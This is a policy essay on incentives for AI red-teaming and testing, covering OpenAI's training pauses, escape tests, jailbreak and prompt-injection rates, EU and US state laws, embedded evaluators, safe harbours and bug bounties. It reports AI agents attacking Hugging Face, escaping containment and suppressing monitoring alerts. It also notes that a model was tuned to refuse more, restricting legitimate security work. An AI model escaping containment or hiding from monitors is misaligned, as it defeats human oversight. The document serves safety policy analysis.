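OpenAI also made changes that could outlast the pauses. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The company trains its frontier models without live internet access. It has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the research systems, reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. These tests red-team OpenAI's own laboratory and address the failure that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

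Anthropic's written policy had moved in the other direction. In February 2026, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses*, the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is the reasoning in the race models, where a team that stops alone falls behind and the danger remains because another team continues.

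Two months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public. This seems consistent with its new policy. Anthropic thought it was months ahead of other companies, which is the kind of lead the policy requires, and holding back a release is different from pausing development. The policy will face a harder test when Anthropic finds a serious danger in a model and a rival is only weeks behind.

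### Do customers' problems get the most attention?

Some results for GPT-6 Astra fit the prediction that developers work hardest on failures that hurt paying customers, such as prompt injection. In OpenAI's tests, the share of hidden instructions that succeeded fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. For cyber misuse, which mostly hurts outsiders, the share of jailbreak requests that the model failed to refuse fell by a factor of about five, from 41% to 8.5%.

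This comparison is suggestive at best, because OpenAI built the cyber test from deliberately difficult attacks and nobody knows whether the two tests are equally hard. The cyber figures also don't reflect the filters and account monitoring that OpenAI adds around the model.

The subjects of the system card, however, suggest that OpenAI cares about more than product faults. According to its contents list, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) spends 13 pages on unsafe answers, jailbreaks, prompt injection, health advice and invented facts. The next 51 pages cover whether the model obeys restrictions and whether people can monitor its reasoning, followed by a chapter on its most dangerous capabilities. Page counts measure how much a company reports, not how hard it worked. The 51 pages also concern harm to customers as well as outsiders, since a model that ignores restrictions can delete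 a customer's files.

OpenAI has also made its products worse for some customers to protect other people. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that if monitoring flags one of Astra's actions, a ChatGPT user may have to review it, while a task running through a business's own software stops. Early tests showed that GPT-6.2 Astra resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI made it refuse more high-risk requests. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the change restricts some legitimate security research and that the model is less useful than its predecessor for permitted cyber work.

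Other developers besides OpenAI have also acted on a danger to outsiders. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

These precautions don't refute the prediction, because it concerns effort in proportion to harm, and nobody has published the hours or money that a developer spends on each risk. Serious but gradual harms to outsiders are a better test. OpenAI's 2025 framework gives priority only to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and said it would handle that risk through rules for the model's behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

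Unlike cybersecurity, persuasion therefore no longer has a capability threshold that can delay a release. The slow loss of trust that worried Ovadya probably wouldn't meet the criteria either, because it is hard to measure and doesn't happen all at once. OpenAI does still pay attention to such harms. The Astra card reports that the model handles requests to commit fraud more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol does, but this result measures one model's behavior, not how much fraud people suffer.

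Whether a harm falls on customers or outsiders doesn't fully explain how much developers test for it. They seem to test extensively for harm to outsiders when it would be sudden, enormous and easy to trace back to the developer. That includes a cyberattack by a company's own agents, but not a million slightly more convincing scam emails.

### Incidents, rivals or regulators

Competition is the most natural explanation for the shorter tests of 2024 and 2025. City AM named Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of, and the UK and US had no binding rules on such testing at the time. But the reports are also consistent with OpenAI having automated part of the work and made smaller changes to each model. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing whether OpenAI tested longer when no rival was about to release a model, and OpenAI has not published the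 dates of its tests.

Competition is a poor explanation for the pauses, because it had not eased. When OpenAI released Astra in September, Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the company as trying to regain the initiative in the AI race. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarises an essay in which OpenAI said that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It wants shared standards so that cautious companies don't lose ground. A company arguing for common rules has a reason to emphasise the disadvantages of caution, but OpenAI's complaint closely matches the race models.

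The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding more to incidents than to regulators. It paused training after the attack on Hugging Face and again after the escape in September, and both times it changed the systems that had failed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that Alabama opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach in late August, after OpenAI had paused training the first time. The company may still have acted partly because it expected investigations and new laws.

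More capable models are another possible explanation for any increase in testing. OpenAI delayed Astra partly because it had come to believe that the model might reach the Critical level, at which its framework required safeguards even during development. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. In the worked example, if a developer already tests, a tenfold rise in the possible harm adds 9.2 weeks to both its testing time and the ideal, so the gap between them stays the same. More testing in 2026 would therefore not show that developers' incentives had improved.

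It is also unclear what the incidents changed. The attack on Hugging Face brought OpenAI bad publicity and an investigation, so it may have raised the share of future harm that the company expects to bear. The company may also have learned that its containment was weaker than it had thought. In the worked example, a developer could go from no testing to two weeks if its share of the harm rose from 10% to 50%, or if it already bore half the harm and corrected its estimate of the danger from 5% to 20%. The difference matters because a lesson about containment may outlast the fear of bad publicity, which can fade once reporters lose interest.

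The evidence comes from very few companies. Most of the reports of short tests and all of the training pauses described here involve OpenAI, and the pauses took place within about three months. Other developers may have tested for longer, paused without announcing it, or released models they should have held back. People who talk to reporters are also more likely to be unhappy with a company's testing than satisfied. The evidence shows that a large developer will sometimes accept a delay, and has done so after tests as well as accidents, but it can't show how often a developer finds a serious flaw and still releases the model on schedule.

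Developers could make much of this easier to check without revealing anything useful to an attacker. For each release, they could publish the dates when outside testers got access and when the developer finalized the model, and the number of serious findings still open at launch. Researchers could then see whether testing gets shorter when a rival is about to release a model.

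## Laws, audits and researcher protections that change the incentives

A government can get developers to test more by making them bear more of the harm, by making their rivals delay releases too, or by raising the chance that somebody finds a flaw they missed. Most of the laws and agreements in place in December 2026 take the last approach. They require developers to publish what they tested or let outsiders check it, but seldom specify how much testing is enough.

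| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Revoked in January 2025 | None set in the order |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
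| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed; SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027 | None for declining to take part in SB 813's voluntary scheme |
| US executive order of June 2026 | In force, voluntary for developers | None |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December | None |

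### US federal policy

The 2023 order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, more than any known model at the time. Developers of these models had to send the Commerce Department their red-team test results and describe what they had done about them. The order set no minimum amount of testing, and a developer could still release a model that did badly on the tests. But because the results went to officials and not to customers, looking for flaws put fewer of a developer's sales at risk than it would under the public disclosure rules that Polinsky and Shavell studied.

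President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) reports that he soon told officials to end all of his predecessor's measures to regulate advanced AI. On 2 June 2026, he signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, which restored a weaker form of government review. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the government now asks for a month of access to advanced models before release, instead of the 90 days in an earlier draft. According to PPC Land (2026), Trump put off signing the 90-day version after objections from the industry and from his former AI adviser David Sacks.

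Such a wait costs a developer much less if its rivals have to wait too. In the worked example, 90 days would cost about $386 million if the developer waited alone, but about $129 million if every rival also waited. Under a voluntary scheme, though, any rival may decline to take part. The month may also cost nothing if the developer is still running its own tests. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Three months later the details of the review were still secret, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish them.

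The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed it. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each signatory promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of it. According to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". That is a narrower question than whether a model is safe enough to release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no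 common auditor or testing method.

On 3 December the signatories agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they are to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027. A company that misses either date faces no penalty beyond embarrassment.

A bipartisan draft federal bill, described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), would go much further. It would require large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for one violation left unrepaired for a year. In exchange, states would be barred for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. After Democrats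 won both houses of Congress in November 2026, Lau, Frame and colleagues wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (1 December 2026) that it was still unclear what form any action on AI would take.

### The European duty to attack the model

The clearest legal duty to red-team is in Article 55 of the EU AI Act. It requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2023 US order. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The European Commission can demand access to a model and test it independently. Under Article 101, it can fine providers that break the rules intentionally or negligently.

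Under these fines, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe $600 million. In the worked example, a developer that bears a tenth of the harm saves about $116 million by skipping the 4.8 weeks of testing that would be best for everyone. It would do better to run the tests if skipping them carried more than about a one-in-five chance of a $600 million fine. But the Act does not say how long adversarial testing should last, so the Commission would have to show that a short test fell below the state of the art.

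A code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in some of the Act's detail. Developers may sign it to show that they comply. Signatories have to assess four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation on a large scale. The code includes manipulation, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework a few months earlier. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they have searched and found nobody qualified. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

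### State laws and a lawsuit

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 resemble SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026. All three make large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws together a de facto national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill, with fines ten times as high and a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but negotiations with the governor removed the ban and the higher fines.

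Only Illinois requires an audit. Latham & Watkins (2026) report that the requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. It begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Each year, an independent auditor will check whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. Carahsoft adds that the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

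An audit of this kind checks whether a developer followed its plan, and does not itself red-team the model. If the plan promised two days of tests for help with biological weapons, the auditor could confirm that the two days took place, and the developer would pass. The audit still makes it harder for a developer to break a promise unnoticed. According to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the plan must also cover risks from models a company uses only internally. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face began with this kind of internal use.

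The fines are too small to change much by themselves. One million dollars is less than the cost of six hours of delay in the worked example. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, so somebody harmed by a model can't sue under it. The law's main effect will probably come from what customers, reporters and other regulators learn from the audits.

California has instead tried to create a supply of competent auditors. Under SB 813, the state will set up independent verification organisations to assess AI models, and will set requirements for their expertise and methods. The California State Senate describes the framework as voluntary. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 adds a public registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence and integrity. Developers don't have to hire any of them, but a company that needs an auditor for Illinois in 2028 will be able to look for one among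 them.

State laws could also lose their force before then. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Broadband Breakfast reported in June that this effort had stalled in the courts.

A successful lawsuit would more directly increase the share of the harm that a developer bears. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order new practices and take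 any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the state is singling it out for a problem every major developer has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

If California wins, developers will have a stronger reason to contain their tests. But the complaint also cites OpenAI's own announcement that its internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and a research report in which the company found that more capable models were harder to supervise. Another developer's lawyers might conclude that it's safer not to look for such problems, or not to write them down. Courts and regulators could reduce this risk by being more lenient about flaws that a company finds and reports than about flaws it should have found but missed.

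### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor can judge only what the developer lets it see. Most outside testers reach a model over the internet, much as customers do. An embedded evaluator instead works at the company for several weeks, with access to internal code, documents and staff.

OpenAI tried this from 21 July to 11 August 2026 with two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research. CNA reports that each sent one researcher. OpenAI had them accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. They could read internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal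 systems. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified the fixes.

OpenAI also controlled publication before the pilot. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

In September Anthropic pledged to give evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four organisations may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task.

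The terms vary a good deal. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models might work secretly against their developer and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions weaken its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. Transluce has only six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI keeps internal. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

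In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that Altman's pledge went further than this arrangement. The evaluators are at OpenAI for short projects, can't read its internal Slack messages, and may speak only to certain people. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which an Illinois auditor would have to check. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during work with outsiders, say the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They have a grievance, but the published terms support part of their complaint.

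OpenAI has given outsiders far more access than a chat window provides. An evaluator with the source code can find a gap in the monitoring that prompting would never uncover. The arrangement is least useful when a developer wants to hide something, because the developer agrees to the scope and can decline to renew.

### Researchers who come uninvited

Many people who find flaws have no agreement with the developer. They are at risk because red teaming involves getting round a model's safeguards, which the terms of service usually forbid. Software that detects abuse can't easily distinguish researchers from criminals. The image company Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen while he was testing whether its generator reproduced scenes from films, and banned him again when he opened new accounts.

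Legal action is rarer but more frightening. US researchers worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and about a section of copyright law that prohibits breaking digital locks. In 2024 researchers asked the US Copyright Office to exempt AI red teaming from the copyright provision. It refused, partly because the obstacles they described, such as losing an account, came from the companies' control of their platforms rather than from copyright law.

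In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and others proposed that developers promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith, provided they follow the company's disclosure rules and respect users' privacy. The promise about accounts only works if somebody knows who the researchers are, so the paper suggests that universities or another independent body vet them in advance, or that companies offer a fair appeal after a suspension. More than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter in support.

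Criminals may claim to be researchers. The promise not to sue doesn't help them much, since it covers only people who behaved responsibly, and a court can examine what they did. Protecting accounts is riskier, because a model may already have given dangerous help by the time anyone reviews the case. That is a good reason to vet researchers, though vetting tends to favour people at well-known institutions over a student who notices a problem.

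Researchers protected by a safe harbour still need to know where to send a report. Longpre and a larger group address this in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). In one of their examples, from 2023, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word endlessly could make it print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. A method like that may work on other companies' models, and the finder has no simple way to warn all of them. The paper proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, a disclosure programme at every developer with legal protection for those who use it, and a shared centre that passes each report to everyone affected. The centre would have been useful in Gray Swan's 2025 contest, where one contestant's template worked against nine models.

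Developers have adopted parts of this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have disclosure programmes with some legal protection for conventional security research. OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal. The EU code goes further, because signatories promise not to retaliate legally or technically against the independent evaluators they give access to, provided the evaluators follow the disclosure rules. The large US developers also share information about flaws and threats through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but only with other members. Few developers have yet made a general promise to leave good-faith researchers' accounts alone.

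### Bug bounties

A bounty gives outsiders both permission and a reason to look for flaws. OpenAI started a programme in 2023 that paid between $200 and $20,000 for security flaws but excluded jailbreaks, and it raised the maximum to $100,000 in 2025. Google's AI programme, started in October 2025, pays up to $30,000, including bonuses, for flaws such as an instruction that makes an assistant unlock a stranger's door. It also excludes jailbreaks, on the grounds that they need long study rather than a single patch.

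Developers pay for jailbreaks on the most dangerous subjects. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in 2024 and up to $25,000 in 2025 for a universal jailbreak. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to ten questions about biological and chemical dangers with one prompt. OpenAI chose the participants and made them sign confidentiality agreements, so the public learns only what the company decides to release.

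These sums are tiny compared with the harm at stake. In the worked example, a developer that bears 10% of a $2 billion harm would gain by paying $25,000 for a flaw even if the flaw had only one chance in 5,000 of causing that harm. The developer also pays only for successes, so a researcher may work for a month and earn nothing. Bounties cover only the failures listed in their rules, and none of these programmes would pay someone for showing that a model makes scam emails more convincing.

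### Box-ticking, leaks and small firms

Critics of mandatory audits expect box-ticking. A developer can hire a friendly firm, agree on an easy scope and collect a certificate. Even an auditor that owns no shares in the company wants to be hired again next year. Such relationships can get very close. For example, thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Published reports and registries with independence standards can help, but not much if auditors merely confirm that a company followed an undemanding plan, so regulators will eventually have to define a sufficient test. The accord leaves this to the companies, which will meet to agree on standards.

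Developers worry more about leaks. CNA reports their concern that evaluators who work inside one company could take its secrets to another. The concern is reasonable because there are few good evaluators and the same ones work for several developers. OpenAI's use of escorts and devices that stay in the office addresses it without restricting what evaluators may conclude. A right to redact also protects secrets, but it can hide failures. Apollo's terms are a better compromise because readers at least learn when missing evidence has weakened a conclusion.

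The rules burden small firms less than the objection suggests. The Illinois audit requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, for which even a $5 million audit would cost less than 1% of revenue. The EU rule depends on computing power, so it can apply to a company with modest sales, but not to one that only builds a product on somebody else's model. The drawback is that a small developer can publish a permissive, fairly capable model without meeting any of the Illinois duties.

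### Whether any measure supports violet teaming

None of the measures requires violet teaming or pays developers to do it. The 2023 order directed the defence and homeland security departments to try using AI to find and fix flaws in government software, but it did not give them access to models before release.

The EU code's examples of safety measures include releasing a model in stages, beginning with vetted users, and offering tools that others can use to reduce the risks the model creates. A developer that ran something like Project Glasswing could therefore probably count it towards compliance. But another developer could comply more cheaply by training its model to refuse and filtering its answers.

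The June 2026 order could do more, because it gives the government early access to models and its stated policy includes hardening public and private computer systems against attack. Suppose an agency used a new model during the month of early access to find flaws in the system that pays pensions, and repaired them before the model's release. This would pass all three tests for violet teaming, and taxpayers would pay for the repairs. But a month is short, given that the serious flaws Mythos Preview found in open-source software took two weeks on average to patch. The order also concentrates on cybersecurity, so a consumer-protection agency that wanted to prepare for more convincing scam emails would probably still have to wait for the public release.
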